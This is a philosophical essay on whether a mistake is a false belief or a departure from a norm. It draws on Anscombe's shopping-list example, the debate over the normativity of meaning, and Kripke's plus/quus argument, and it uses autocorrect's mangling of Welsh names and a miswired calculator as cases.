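# False beliefs and broken norms: what it means to call a system's behaviour a mistake

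## Two ways of being wrong

People use the word *mistake* both for false beliefs and for things done wrongly. A woman who thinks the chemist's is open on Sunday, when it is shut, is mistaken. A typist who hits the wrong key has made a mistake, though she may not have a false belief about anything. The difference is usually explained by saying that a belief is wrong when it does not match the world, whereas an act is neither true nor false and can be wrong only by some standard. Philosophers have mostly argued over this with human beings in mind. The question is harder for things that act but have no beliefs, or none that anyone can be sure of.

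A phone can make a mistake by changing a correctly typed name. Cathal Wogan, a spokesman for a British campaign against the practice, complains in dpa's *I Am Not A Typo* that phones generally try to change his name to Cathedral or Catholic. The Star's *I Am Not A Typo* (2024), a version of the same agency story, adds that the names of two of the campaign's collaborators, Dhruti and Rashmi, become Dorito and Sashimi. In the story's wording, the keyboard inserts the word that the software "assumes" the writer intended. Even if nothing in the phone believes anything about Wogan or about names, people will still call the change a mistake. They seem to be right, because he typed the correct letters and the phone replaced them with wrong ones. It remains to explain what standard makes those letters wrong.

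The *content* of a state or sentence is what it presents as being the case, which determines what would make it true or false. A note on the fridge that reads "the milk is off" has the content that the milk is off, so it is true only if the milk is off. A *belief* is a state of taking some content to be true and relying on it in reasoning and action. For example, a man who believes that his train leaves at ten past nine might still be finishing his coffee at nine. A *representational error* occurs when the content of a state or sentence does not match the world. If the train left at nine, the man's belief is a representational error. So is the line in the old timetable where he found the time, even though a timetable has no beliefs.

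The remaining terms describe behaviour. A *disposition* is a tendency to do a certain thing in certain circumstances, such as a door's tendency to stick in wet weather. A *norm* is a standard by which something counts as correct or incorrect, whoever set it, such as the rule that traffic in Britain keeps to the left. A *normative error* is a behaviour or disposition that departs from a norm. A visitor who drives on the right in Leeds commits one, and may do so while knowing that the British drive on the left. The sticking door is a less clear case. It doesn't describe anything, so it can't be wrong in that sense, and calling it faulty assumes a standard for doors.

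By these definitions, the change to Wogan's name looks like a normative error, at least until someone shows that a state inside the phone represents "Cathal" as not being a word.

### The shopper and the detective

The best-known way of separating the two kinds of error is a story from section 32 of Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (Frost, 2012) quotes in full. A man goes round town with a shopping list. The list expresses what he intends to buy if he wrote it himself, and it is an order if his wife gave it to him. A detective follows him and makes a second list, of everything the man buys.

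Suppose the shopper's list has butter on it, but his basket has margarine in it. Anscombe held that if this mismatch is the only thing wrong, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance". Her evidence is what would count as correcting it. If his wife points to the margarine, he can't put things right by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. But if it is the detective's paper that reads "butter", the mistake is in the record, and crossing out the word is the right correction. The two papers may be identical, but they serve different purposes, so the basket has to match the shopper's list, while the detective's list has to match the basket. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* describes the contrast in terms of these corrections, with the detective altering his list and the shopper having to alter what is in the basket.

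Philosophers now call this a difference in *direction of fit*. *Direction of Fit* (2013), an encyclopedia article on ethics, gives the standard labels, mind-to-world for beliefs and world-to-mind for desires. A belief is supposed to fit the world, as the record is supposed to fit the basket, while the world would have to come to fit a desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts many mental states this way, grouping suspecting and expecting with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire.

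The labels make the distinction look clearer than it is. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) report the common slogan that beliefs "aim to track the world" and desires "aim to impose themselves onto the world", then argue against the accounts built on it. Frost calls the whole idea hopeless, partly because nobody has said what it means for the world to be "supposed to" fit a desire. Mark Platts wrote that false beliefs should be discarded and that the world, "crudely", should be changed to fit our desires. Frost objects to the qualifier "crudely". If the "should" is moral, the claim plainly fails for somebody's desire to commit a murder out of curiosity. If it is about reasons for action, Platts may have to assume that every desire gives its owner a decisive reason to fulfil it, which Frost thinks is unreasonably strong.

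Michael Smith tried to distinguish belief from desire without using an "ought". On his account, a belief tends to disappear when the believer perceives that things are otherwise, while a desire tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to change things. Frost gives counterexamples to both claims. Someone who wants the car to be red now, and sees that it isn't, may well stop wanting it. Someone who has long trusted a friend may go on believing in the friend's innocence however guilty the friend appears.

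Anscombe's own comparison survives. On Frost's reading, she compared a state, belief, with an event, someone doing something, rather than comparing two kinds of mental state. An unfulfilled desire is not a mistake, so a person who has a passing, unwelcome urge and does nothing about it has not made one. A mistake in performance requires both an action and a standard that settles what would have counted as success. Even then, not every mismatch between a shopping list and what the shopper buys is a mistake in performance. Anscombe allowed that a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells any, makes no such mistake when he comes home without it.

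This reading helps with the phone, because replacing a name is also an event, and we can ask what standard it fell short of without first showing that the phone has desires. Frost would not welcome this use of the reading, since the dissertation begins by denying that things without minds, such as rocks and pistons, make mistakes.

### A toddler and a blind date

Roth (2003), in *Mistakes*, argues that a mistake can occur without anyone breaking a rule, even if a mistake in performance needs a standard. One of his two examples is his toddler daughter, Emma, who showed him that she could count. She counted the objects in front of her correctly, then kept going, pointing at the same objects again and giving them higher and higher numbers. She lacked a rule that is part of what counting is, so helping her means teaching her that rule.

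The other example comes from a television programme called "Blind Date". A contestant does something to impress the person across the table, Roth winces and thinks "Mistake; that won't work", and it doesn't. Roth finds no missing rule here, because a rule has to exclude something, and nobody has a theory that sorts the acts that must impress from the acts that can't. The contestant had a false belief about what sort of act this was. Roth accepts from Peter Winch, a philosopher of social science, that following a rule makes sense only where one could make a mistake in following it. But from this example he concludes that there can also be mistakes where there is no rule.

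The contrast is a good one, but it shows less than it may seem to. Roth is arguing against a theory that explains social life by shared rules, and he is right that the contestant broke none. But a norm in the wider sense is any standard of correctness, and the contestant failed to meet one, his own aim to impress. His case differs from Emma's because he carried out his plan correctly, telling the story or making the gesture just as he had meant to. The plan rested on a false belief about the other person, and once that was corrected he would have had nothing more to learn.

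Emma's case is the reverse. She may well have ended up with a false belief, such as that there were fourteen blocks on the floor when there were seven. Someone could tell her that there are seven, and she might accept it, but she would still go round twice the next time she counted.

### Belief, action and worth

In *The Ways of Error*, Nicholas Rescher (2009) treats every error as falling short of some purpose that a person has or should have, and sorts errors by the purpose that suffers. Cognitive error is failure to get at the truth. Practical error is failure to meet the objectives of action, and his example is typing "casual" when one means "causal". Evaluative error is getting the worth of something wrong. He suggests that cognitive errors reflect on a person's intellect, practical errors on their competence, and evaluative errors on their judgement or even character.

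Evaluative errors are hard to classify as errors of either belief or behaviour. Rescher rules them out in matters of taste alone. If a reader finds parts of *Don Quixote* boring, that is a fact about the reader, and there may be no further fact about whether those parts are boring. In other matters, he thinks people can misjudge what things are worth. One could then describe a miser's error as a false belief about the value of money, or as a failure to care about money in the way people ought to. Which description is right depends on whether there are truths about value, and Rescher's classification allows either.

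He is more helpful on how the kinds of error combine. In a creature that acts on its beliefs, errors of one kind lead to errors of another. Anscombe's shopper is a likely example, since most people who come home with margarine mistook it for butter in the shop, and that false belief led to the faulty performance. The detective's case runs in the opposite direction. Keeping a record is itself an action, so he may end up with a false record because his pen slipped. J. L. Austin's story of two donkeys, which Roth retells, illustrates the same point. A man decides to shoot his own donkey, aims carefully at an animal in the field, kills it, and finds that it was his neighbour's. His aim was perfect, but his belief about the target was false. If the animals had moved as he fired and the bullet had hit the wrong one, his belief could have been true and the shot would have missed its target. Austin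 used the two versions to ask when one should say "by mistake" and when "by accident".

Lloyd Humberstone, who wrote an influential paper on direction of fit, held that every mistake in performance comes from a false belief. Anscombe disagreed. In her example, a person says to herself "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. We could try to attribute to her the belief that B is A, but Frost points out that we don't have to. She may have known where both buttons were and what each did, and her thumb may just have landed in the wrong place. *Slips, Thoughts and Actions* (Felix 2015) defines slips as errors in performance in which the agent violates her own governing intention, which doesn't require a false belief either. Anscombe seems to be right, because explaining every fumble by a hidden false belief would mean crediting people with beliefs that they would deny having and that explain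 nothing except the fumble.

False beliefs can also occur without any bungled action. People may never act on the false things they learned from their parents or from idle observation. In an example from Rescher, an operator must throw the left-hand switch when a light turns green and the right-hand switch when it turns red. He confuses red with green and left with right. The confusions cancel, so he always throws the correct switch, and someone who watched only the switches would see no mistake. Correct behaviour is therefore weak evidence of true belief. The Button B case shows the same for incorrect behaviour and false belief.

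### Which change would remove the error?

Anscombe's attention to repairs suggests a working test, which is whether one would remove an error by changing what somebody believes or by changing what somebody does. The detective who wrote "butter" only has to correct the record. The typist who wrote "casual" already knows which word she wanted, so she has no belief to correct and has to retype the word. Emma needs a different way of counting. The contestant needs a more accurate idea of what his date enjoys, and his behaviour will then change without separate correction.

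In mixed cases, whether correcting the false belief also corrects the error depends on when it happens. Suppose a shopper thinks a tub of margarine is butter. If a shop assistant tells him at the shelf what the tub contains, he can take the butter instead. If he finds out at home, he still has the margarine and has to go back to the shop. The false belief explains how the error came about, but by then the purchase itself needs changing. A sound diagnosis of a mixed error includes both the false belief and the wrong purchase, since someone who knows only about the purchase will send him back to the shop without telling him how to recognise butter.

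The test is a guide to where the repair belongs, but it does not supply the standard that makes a repair necessary. If there were no shopping list or order, and the man didn't care what he spread on his toast, margarine would be as good a purchase as any other.

With software, it is hard to tell even whether a repair corrected something the software took to be true or changed what the software does. Cambrian News' *Correct autocorrect Microsoft adds Welsh names to dictionaries thanks to campaign* reports that, after a long campaign, Microsoft updated its English (UK) dictionaries so that names such as Seren and Osian are no longer underlined in red. Purpose Awards' *I Am Not A Typo*, the campaign's own award entry, dates Microsoft's agreement to December 2025. A spell-checker's word list could be a record of the words people use, like the detective's paper, or an instruction about which strings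 to leave alone, like the shopper's, and the list's contents do not show which it is.

The detective's case also raises the question of whether a false belief breaches a norm just by being false. His record seemed to be wrong simply because it didn't match the basket, with no norm needed to make it wrong. Yet Platts called falsity "a decisive failing" in a belief, and Frost holds that a standard of correctness is part of what makes a state a belief. Rescher adds that a person who asks his garage mechanic for medical advice has gone wrong even if the advice happens to be true, so belief is evidently subject to some norms besides truth. If truth is also a norm of belief, representational error is a special case of normative error rather than a separate way of being wrong.

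It is hard to find any norm for the phone. The shopper is judged against a list that he or his wife wrote, and Emma against the way people count. Rescher says that devices don't commit errors but malfunction, which means that they fail "to work as intended by their deviser". On this view, the standard is what the designer intended. But a keyboard that turns Cathal into Cathedral may be working just as its designers intended, and Wogan still has a complaint. This leaves open where a norm for a system without beliefs comes from.

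## Whether a false belief also breaks a norm

The detective's record was wrong about the basket but may not have broken any norm, and the same may be true of false beliefs. Yet people say that someone with a false belief has gone wrong, and they expect him to drop it when he finds out that it is false. Either the falsehood alone explains this, or there is also a standard that requires beliefs to be true.

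*Normativists* hold that nothing can have meaning or content unless some norm is in force, and *anti-normativists* deny this. Most of their debate has been about words rather than beliefs. The debate goes back to a sceptical argument about meaning in Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Part of that argument is the claim that what someone means by a word bears on how she should use it, not just on how she will.

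### From "correct" to "ought"

Paul Boghossian gave the best-known argument for normativism in 1989. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) calls it the simple argument. It has one premise and one conclusion:

1. If "green" means green for a speaker, it is correct for her to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
2. So if "green" means green for a speaker, she ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

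To apply a word, in this sense, is to say of something that it has the property the word stands for. Someone who asks whether a door is green uses the word without applying it. Hardly anyone disputes the premise. Even Anandi Hattiangadi, one of the argument's main critics, agrees that terms must have correctness conditions in order to mean anything, as Whiting notes in *What is the Normativity of Meaning?*

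The conclusion is harder to state because, read literally, it requires a speaker to call every green thing green, including each leaf in the park. She couldn't do that, and many philosophers accept that if a person ought to do something, she can do it. What the conclusion requires therefore depends largely on how much of the sentence the "ought" covers.

On the *narrow-scope* reading, the obligation covers only the act of applying the word. If "green" means green for a speaker, and a leaf is green, then she ought to call it green. Philosophers who prefer this reading want meaning to bind the speaker, so that once the facts are in place she has exactly one way to meet the obligation. But this reading still obliges her to call every green leaf in the park green. On an intermediate reading, if "green" means green for her, she ought to bring her use of the word into line with which things are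 green. She is then under the obligation even when nothing green is in sight, which some find closer to the original intuition, but the problem of having to label every leaf remains.

The *wide-scope* reading puts the whole conditional under the "ought", including the part about meaning. She ought to see to it that, if "green" means green for her, she applies it to all green things and to nothing else. She can meet this obligation without visiting the park, because she can stop meaning green by the word. But someone about to call a red door green could also satisfy the norm by changing what she means by "green", which has nothing to do with getting the colour of the door right.

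Whiting once proposed a weaker conclusion, that she ought to apply "green" to a thing *only if* it is green. This removes the duty to label leaves, but Krister Bykvist and Hattiangadi replied that it is too weak. If the door is red, it follows only that she has no duty to call it green. That doesn't forbid her from calling it green, just as a party guest who has no duty to sing is not forbidden from singing.

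Replacing "ought" with "may" avoids both difficulties. If "green" means green for her, she may apply it to a thing if and only if the thing is green. She doesn't have to apply the word to every green thing, so the leaves are no longer a problem. She also may not call the red door green, so the norm now rules something out. Whiting adds that other considerations can outweigh the norm. For example, a person should call a blue object red if that is the only way to save their children's lives.

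### Sorting true from false

The "may" version seems to be the best statement of what normativists want to conclude. Anti-normativists object that no version follows from the premise. They think "correct" in the premise only sorts uses of the word into true and false ones, as a farmer might sort eggs into brown and white without thinking anything is wrong with the white ones. If a speaker calls a red door green, it follows that what she said is false, but one needs a further premise to conclude that she failed to do what she ought to have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske, Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss among those who take this position. Glüer and Wikforss extend the point from words to thoughts in *Against Content Normativity* (2009), where they call the link between content and correctness conditions "normatively innocent".

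Anti-normativists can also explain why meaning seems to involve an "ought". Hattiangadi compares meaning with the weather, in a passage that Liebesman quotes in *The Normativity of Meaning*. I ought to carry an umbrella when it rains, but a theory of rain doesn't have to account for that, because the obligation also depends on my wish to stay dry. Similarly, a speaker who wants people to understand her has a reason to call green things green. Hattiangadi thinks the obligation disappears if neither the speaker nor her audience cares whether what she says is true. Whiting replies that a speaker who says something false in that case still violates a norm, though not a serious one.

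Hattiangadi seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. Suppose two friends pass a long drive by telling each other tall stories. Their sentences are false only because the words keep their ordinary meanings, so neither friend seems to have misused English.

Normativists also appeal to the word "correct", which sounds like a term of approval but may be ambiguous. In *The Unruly Mind*, Schnurr (2017) suggests that one could reprimand a rude person by saying that his remark about how tired somebody looked "was correct, but it was not correct". This is awkward but not contradictory, because the remark was true and he shouldn't have made it. It is trivial that beliefs are correct when they are true if "correct" just means "true", but if it means "appropriate", normativists have to argue that truth is what makes a belief appropriate. Schnurr also describes a counsellor who says that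 a recovering alcoholic has "all the correct beliefs" because they help him stay sober, while implying that they aren't true.

A defender of the truth norm could answer that beliefs are subject to more than one standard and that the counsellor has another in mind. That answer is reasonable, but the simple argument still fails because it depends on the norm following from the meaning of "correct" alone.

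### Playing the right notes

Gideon Rosen distinguished the feature that makes something correct from the judgment that it is correct, which are easy to confuse when we use the word "correct". When a pianist plays the Moonlight Sonata correctly, she strikes the notes in the score. Someone could describe that feature of her performance by listing the keys she pressed, without judging the performance. Calling the performance correct adds that it has the feature that makes performances of that piece correct. If she had been improvising and happened to press the same keys, the list would be the same, but she would have had no score to follow correctly.

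Normativists can therefore grant that truth is a non-normative relation between a word and a thing, and still hold that calling a use correct adds that the use needed to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this shows only what someone *could* mean by "correct". Both notions classify the same uses of "green" as correct, so the normativist must explain why a theory of meaning needs the normative one. In the sonata example, the standard obviously comes from the pianist's decision to play that piece, and something would also have to supply the standard for "green".

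Boghossian later returned to the argument in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*. He remarks that some philosophers cite him as a strong supporter of the normativity of meaning and others as a strong opponent, which he admits is not a good sign of clarity. He concedes that correctness does not imply an "ought" about what to say. If someone means addition by "+", it is correct for her to say that 68 + 57 = 125. But if she wants to mislead her audience, she ought to give some other number.

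Boghossian holds that correctness is normative because calling something correct appeals to a standard, whether or not anyone ought to do anything about it. His evidence is what we say about false beliefs. Suppose someone has planted evidence against an innocent woman. A careful juror may be right to conclude that she is guilty, because the evidence supports it, and it would be unfair to blame him. Yet something is wrong with his belief. Boghossian calls such a belief defective, and he thinks that a person who didn't see this wouldn't understand what belief is.

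This claim is more modest than Kripke's, but it may be enough. A norm need only be a standard, so a false belief can depart from one even if the believer has neglected no duty. The anti-normativist argument that correctness implies no "ought" therefore does not refute Boghossian's later position. The egg-sorting objection is still a problem for him, because he has to show that falsehood is a defect in a belief and not just a property some beliefs have.

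### A false thought that is not a mistake

Reiland, in *Linguistic Mistakes*, gives some reason to think that falsehood alone doesn't make something a mistake. He sets two conditions for an act or state to be correct or incorrect in the way that beliefs are. It must have content that could be true or false, and a norm of truth must govern it (or another norm that requires truth, such as a norm of knowledge). His example is the proposition that Gottlob Frege, the German logician, is British. A student who believes this is mistaken. If she merely calls it to mind, the thought is just as false, but she has made no mistake because it meets only the first condition.

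A sentence can be false without breaking a norm. Someone trying out a new pen might write "the milk is off" when the milk is fresh. The sentence is false, but nobody would tell him to correct it. If he then sticks the paper on the fridge for the rest of the household to read, he has misinformed them.

An anti-normativist could explain the difference without appealing to norms, as Reiland does. The student who believes that Frege was British *takes it to be true*, while the student who idly entertains the thought does not. The anti-normativist could say that a mistake is taking something to be true when it is false. The cases don't settle which explanation is right, but they show that a mismatch between a content and the world is not enough for a mistake. How the person holds the content also matters.

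This also bears on whether a norm belongs to content as such or only to belief. In *The Normativity of Content*, Boghossian (2003) points out that attitudes with no norm of truth can have the same content as beliefs. Ebenezer may want Al Gore to be the next president, or merely entertain the thought, and neither attitude is incorrect if Gore loses. If content itself were normative, one would expect the norm to apply to these attitudes too. Boghossian thought that content might still be normative indirectly, if nobody could understand content without first understanding belief. Wanting it to snow, for example, seems to involve believing that it isn't snowing, or at least being unsure. But he could not show that merely entertaining a thought depends on belief in the same way, and he left the matter open. In his later essay he finds it more sensible to attribute the different norms to the different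 attitudes.

Some normativists make the bolder claim that norms give thoughts their content. On this view, a thought is about addition because the thinker is subject to certain rules for reasoning with it. Critics object that if the thinker has to follow the rules, she seems to need a prior thought about what they require, which would need content of its own, and so on without end. Several philosophers avoid this regress by holding that the rules can apply to her whether or not she follows them. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that every false belief breaks a rule. Similarly, the rules of football make own goals possible, but a player who scores one hasn't broken any of them.

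### Calling an old road arcane

Misusing a word is a different mistake from saying something false. Suppose a woman thinks "arcane" means ancient and calls a Roman road arcane. Her belief about the road is true, but she has used the wrong word. Reiland uses this example, which comes from Alan Millar, to argue that there are distinctively linguistic mistakes. On his account, a word in a public language such as English is for use in certain conditions, and a speaker misuses it if she tries to use it with its meaning when those conditions don't hold.

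His simplest example is a visitor to Tallinn who has learned the Estonian for "Hello!" and "Goodbye!" from a friend but mixes them up and greets his hosts with "Nägemist!", which means "Goodbye!" The visitor has made a mistake, but he hasn't said anything untrue, because a greeting is neither true nor false.

Either kind of error can also occur without the other in the same type of sentence. Whiting describes a speaker named Bekki who mistakes a male cat for a female fox and calls it a vixen. She says something false, but she uses the word as English speakers do. Mike mistakes a female fox for a male cat and calls it a vixen. He says something true, but he seems to be misusing the word.

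Whiting doubts that misusing a word is a mistake in any sense that matters to meaning. In a passage that Reiland quotes, he suggests that a person who uses a word for red to speak of blue may be speaking a variant of English or introducing an innovation. If she intended to speak proper English, she has failed to do what she intended, but that is a fact about her intention. Akeel Bilgrami similarly thinks that the only norm here is to speak as others do if doing so is useful.

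Reiland answers that without the intention to speak Estonian, the visitor wouldn't be speaking Estonian, so the intention can't be optional. He also observes that people who learn they have misunderstood a word change how they use it. The woman with the Roman road won't normally insist that she was speaking her own dialect. Reiland admits that his case depends on the assumption that meanings belong to words in a shared language. Followers of Donald Davidson, who think that speakers give their words meaning on each occasion, will disagree. Reiland's view seems closer to what happens in ordinary corrections of ordinary speakers.

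Even so, the norm he has found is mild. He compares it to the norms of law, etiquette and games, which settle what counts as correct without necessarily giving anyone a reason to comply. He also doesn't count slips of the tongue as misuse. A man who means to say "beech" but says "oak" was never trying to use "oak" with its meaning, so he has not misunderstood or misused it. He has made an error of performance, like the typist who wrote "casual".

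The woman in the Roman road example has a false belief about the word "arcane", which explains why she said what she did. But her error in speaking is that she departed from English usage, and it would be an error even if everything she believed about roads were true. Whether her belief about the word also breaks a norm, just because it is false, depends on one's view of belief in general.

### Does belief aim at truth?

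Bernard Williams suggested in 1973 that belief aims at truth, a metaphor that philosophers have since tried to make more definite. Shackel (2014), in *The Nought Belief Paradox*, quotes David Velleman's version, which holds as a conceptual truth that beliefs are "correct when true and incorrect when false". As Shackel notes, this would be trivial if "correct" only meant "true", so its defenders generally treat "correct" as normative.

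Ralph Wedgwood tried to show that the norm belongs to the nature of belief. In his view, anyone who judges that it would be incorrect to believe something is directly committed to not believing it. He also argued that types of mental state differ in the conditions under which they count as correct, rational and so on. If two states shared all of these conditions, he argued, it would be hard to see how they could be of different types.

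Boghossian's norm is that one ought to believe something only if it is true. He rejects the converse, that one ought to believe whatever is true, because nobody could believe every truth. Allan Gibbard had worried that if truths generate norms in this way, every fact would be normative. For example, if George Mallory reached the summit of Everest, it is permissible to believe that he did, so a fact about mountaineering seems to imply a norm. Boghossian replies that a fact is normative only if understanding it requires grasping the norm. A child could understand what it is for Mallory to reach the summit without any notion of what people ought to believe. But he thinks nobody understands what it is for Ebenezer to *believe* that Mallory reached it without understanding that Ebenezer ought to believe this only if Mallory did.

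A person who knowingly asserts something false has still made an assertion. Boghossian holds that the norm on belief, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the believer wants or decides.

Critics have raised several objections to the norm. Bykvist and Hattiangadi pointed to propositions such as "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining". This could easily be true, but it would become false as soon as anyone believed it, so a norm that required people to believe all truths would require the impossible. The objection affects only the demand to believe all truths, which Boghossian had already given up. *Belief norms and blindspots* argues that such propositions are not a problem for a negative norm, which only rules out false beliefs.

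Glüer and Wikforss object that the norm "believe it only if it is true" couldn't guide anyone. To apply it, a person must first decide whether the claim is true, and by then she has already formed the belief. If she has concluded that the shop is open, she will think the norm supports her belief, even if the sign on the door reads "Closed". This is a serious objection to treating the norm as an instruction, but it has less force if the norm is a standard for judging beliefs. Boghossian compares the rule that one ought to buy low and sell high. Investors can't follow that rule just by consulting it, but it does determine whether they did well. People can follow rules about evidence, and he thinks those rules make sense only because belief ought to be true.

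Schnurr raises a problem about what is special to belief. People also call guesses and suspicions correct when they turn out to be true. If this shows that a norm of truth governs belief, it should show the same for guesses, and then the norm can't be what makes a state a belief rather than a guess. Moreover, guesses are useful just when a person doesn't have enough evidence for a belief. A visitor to a village fête who guesses that a jar of four hundred sweets holds three hundred has guessed wrong, but he has done exactly what the stallholder asked. One can take the example to show either that even guesses have truth as a standard or that people call a thing wrong when they mean only that it is false.

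Papineau (1999) accepts that people ought to form their beliefs in certain ways, but he denies that truth itself is normative. He thinks the "ought" comes from moral or personal reasons for valuing the truth in a particular case. A traveller has a personal reason to get the time of her train right because she wants to catch it, and a doctor has a moral reason to get the dose right. On Papineau's view, if a man has a false belief about the number of tiles in the station floor, and nobody will ever use the number, there may be nothing he ought to have done differently.

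Boghossian would say that the belief about the tiles is still defective. We can't use how people talk to choose between the two views. Anyone who counted the tiles would tell the man that he was wrong, which seems to fit Boghossian's view, but they would tell the man at the fête the same thing. The way belief works does favour Boghossian. The man will normally stop believing his number when he sees the true one, even if he never cared about tiles, whereas he could go on entertaining the false number for as long as he liked. An anti-normativist can accept this description of how belief works and deny that it shows how belief *ought* to work.

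Benjamin Jarvis proposes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a map is correct or incorrect only because its purpose is to represent the ground, and that belief likewise has the purpose of representing the world. The standard then applies to the map or the belief, not to a person, so it doesn't matter whether anyone can follow it. But because the norm depends on the purpose of a state such as belief, anyone who accepts the proposal still has to explain what gives the state that purpose.

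Both positions are therefore defensible. If a standard of truth is part of what makes a state a belief, every false belief breaks a norm, and representational error is a kind of normative error, at least for beliefs. If it isn't, a false belief is a mismatch with the world, which becomes a fault only when something else supplies a norm, such as the believer's plans, a moral duty or the rules of a shared practice.

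Sentences and records fit the anti-normativist account more easily. An out-of-date railway timetable is just as false framed on a pub wall as it is on a station platform, but only the one on the platform ought to be replaced, because passengers rely on it.

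## Why a disposition is not wrong by itself

A disposition has no content, so one cannot check it against the world as one can check a timetable against the trains. The tendency of Roth's daughter Emma to go round the blocks a second time is not a claim that there are fourteen of them, or a claim about anything else. Kripke's sceptical argument about meaning gives reasons for thinking that nobody could find the error in the tendency itself, however closely they studied it.

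### Plus and quus

Suppose a girl has learned to add but has never added a number as large as 57. (There must be some number she has never reached, so the choice of 57 does no harm.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she says 125. Kripke's sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, if she wanted to go on using "+" as she had always used it. He suggests that by "+" she had meant a function called *quus*, which works like this:

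- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Addition and quus both give 22 for 12 and 10, and they agree on every other sum she has done, so her past answers fit both.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two ways in which 125 could be correct. It is the sum of 68 and 57, whatever anyone means by any symbol. It is also the right answer to what the girl was asked, but only if she means addition by "+". The sceptic accepts the arithmetic and disputes only that she means addition. He grants that she remembers everything she has done and calculates perfectly, and he lets her cite any fact about herself, mental or physical. She can't cite an earlier decision to answer 125 in this case, because the case had never come up. In a passage from Kripke reproduced in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, the speaker admits that "I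 gave myself only a finite number of examples". If she says that she learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them, the sceptic asks whether by "count" she meant counting or *quounting*, which similarly matches counting in her past cases but not in this one.

An obvious reply is that she would have said 125 if asked earlier. That is true, and it distinguishes her from a child who would have said 5. This reply leads to *dispositionalism*, the theory that to mean addition by "+" is just to be disposed to answer with the sum. Kripke's main objection is that this tells us what she would say, when the question was what she should say. He calls the relation between what she means by "+" and how she later uses it "normative, not descriptive". Similarly, a glass is disposed to shatter when a rock hits it, but it doesn't follow that it ought to shatter.

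More detail about the girl's dispositions would not explain how she could be mistaken. Even a complete inventory of them would be like the record Anscombe's detective keeps of what the shopper buys. If she answers 5 where the inventory lists 125, the inventory is wrong about her and needs correcting. For *her* to be wrong, there must also be a standard her answer should meet, as the shopper's list is for what he buys. The detective's record does not become such a standard however many entries he adds.

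Kripke may claim too much when he speaks of what the girl "ought" to say, since the step from correct use to duty is doubtful. But his argument requires only that some answers are correct and others are not. Verheggen (2011), in *Semantic Normativity and Naturalism*, starts from that weaker premise and argues that no disposition, mental picture or other item, "considered in itself", can settle which uses of a word are correct, because somebody must first interpret the item. Kripke's own solution was that people may say the girl means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough. Verheggen objects that a community's habits need interpreting as much as one speaker's. If nobody in a village had ever added a number above 56, the villagers' shared habits would no more settle which answers are correct for larger numbers than the girl's habits do.

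### Six and five make ten

Real mistakes raise the same difficulty without any strange functions. Suppose a boy regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. His teacher will say that he is adding and gets these sums wrong. A dispositionalist can't say this, because on that theory we work out what the boy means from the answers he is disposed to give. Since those answers aren't the correct sums, the theory implies that he doesn't mean addition and that his answers are correct for whatever function he does mean.

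A pupil who gives an answer other than 11 for 6 + 5 may be adding badly, or he may be correctly working out some other function. Both descriptions predict the same answers, however long anyone watches him. The teacher should show him that 6 + 5 is 11 if he is adding badly, but doing so would spoil a sound method if he is working out the other function. She has good reasons to think he is adding badly, such as that he is in an arithmetic lesson and hopes for a tick, but those reasons don't come from the answers he is disposed to give.

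### A calculator that prints 5

Kripke denied that physics alone determines which program a machine is running, even though an engineer can open the machine and see how it works. He discussed this in a footnote in his 1982 book and again in lectures in 1984. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) reconstructs the argument from a transcript. Kripke was arguing against functionalism in the philosophy of mind, especially the version that compares mental processes to a program running on the brain. That version requires a fact about which program a physical object is running.

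No actual machine gives the product of every pair of numbers it could be fed, because its storage is limited. If multiplying required that, no machine would multiply. Kripke spent much of the lecture explaining why a finite automaton, the mathematical model of a device with limited storage, can add but can't multiply.

Appealing to a Turing machine, which has unlimited memory, doesn't help. Kripke remarked that a so-called Turing machine is really an abstract program, which physical devices carry out imperfectly. Devices sometimes malfunction and eventually break down for good, so a device's outputs over its whole life will fit many functions besides multiplication. Burgess invents one called nultiplication, which gives the product when the inputs are below some number N and zero otherwise. N is larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, so no calculator will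 ever receive an input that shows which of the two functions it was computing.

An object malfunctions only when *considered as* carrying out a certain program. In the same physical state, it may be working perfectly when considered as carrying out another. Malfunctioning is therefore not a physical property that an object has by itself, as weight is. This is Kripke's answer to the natural next proposal, which is to say what the machine would do if it never malfunctioned. Burgess calls this answer the most crucial point in the discussion.

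A pocket calculator prints 5 for 68 + 57, and an engineer finds that a blob of solder joining two contacts forces this result whenever somebody enters a number of 57 or more. The solder is a fault if the calculator is meant to be an adder, but a necessary part if it is meant to be a quus-machine, so removing it would repair the one and break the other. She could measure every current in the circuit without finding out which machine it was meant to be. Feser (2012) makes the same point in *Kripke contra computationalism*. Calling the 5 a malfunction doesn't answer the sceptic, because whether it is one depends on which program the machine is running, and that is what the sceptic was asking.

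In practice the engineer would read the box or ring the manufacturer to find out what the calculator was designed to compute. That specification makes the 5 an error. People overlook its importance because nearly every calculator they meet has a maker. Kripke imagined a computing device that had just fallen from the sky. One might learn to predict everything it printed and still be unable to say that any of it was wrong. Burgess thinks a brain is in the same position unless it had a designer who has told us his intentions, although some philosophers believe natural selection can take the designer's place.

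Manufacturers write specifications in words and symbols, so the sceptic can also ask whether they meant addition or quus. If his argument works completely, it removes the manufacturer's standard as well as the calculator's. But one can believe that people do mean addition, however they manage it, and still accept what Kripke says about the machine. The 5 is then wrong because of what the makers wanted, not because of anything in the circuit alone. Burgess questions how far the argument reaches, because he can't see how it would apply to versions of functionalism that define mental states by their usual causes and effects and don't mention programs.

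### Ideal conditions

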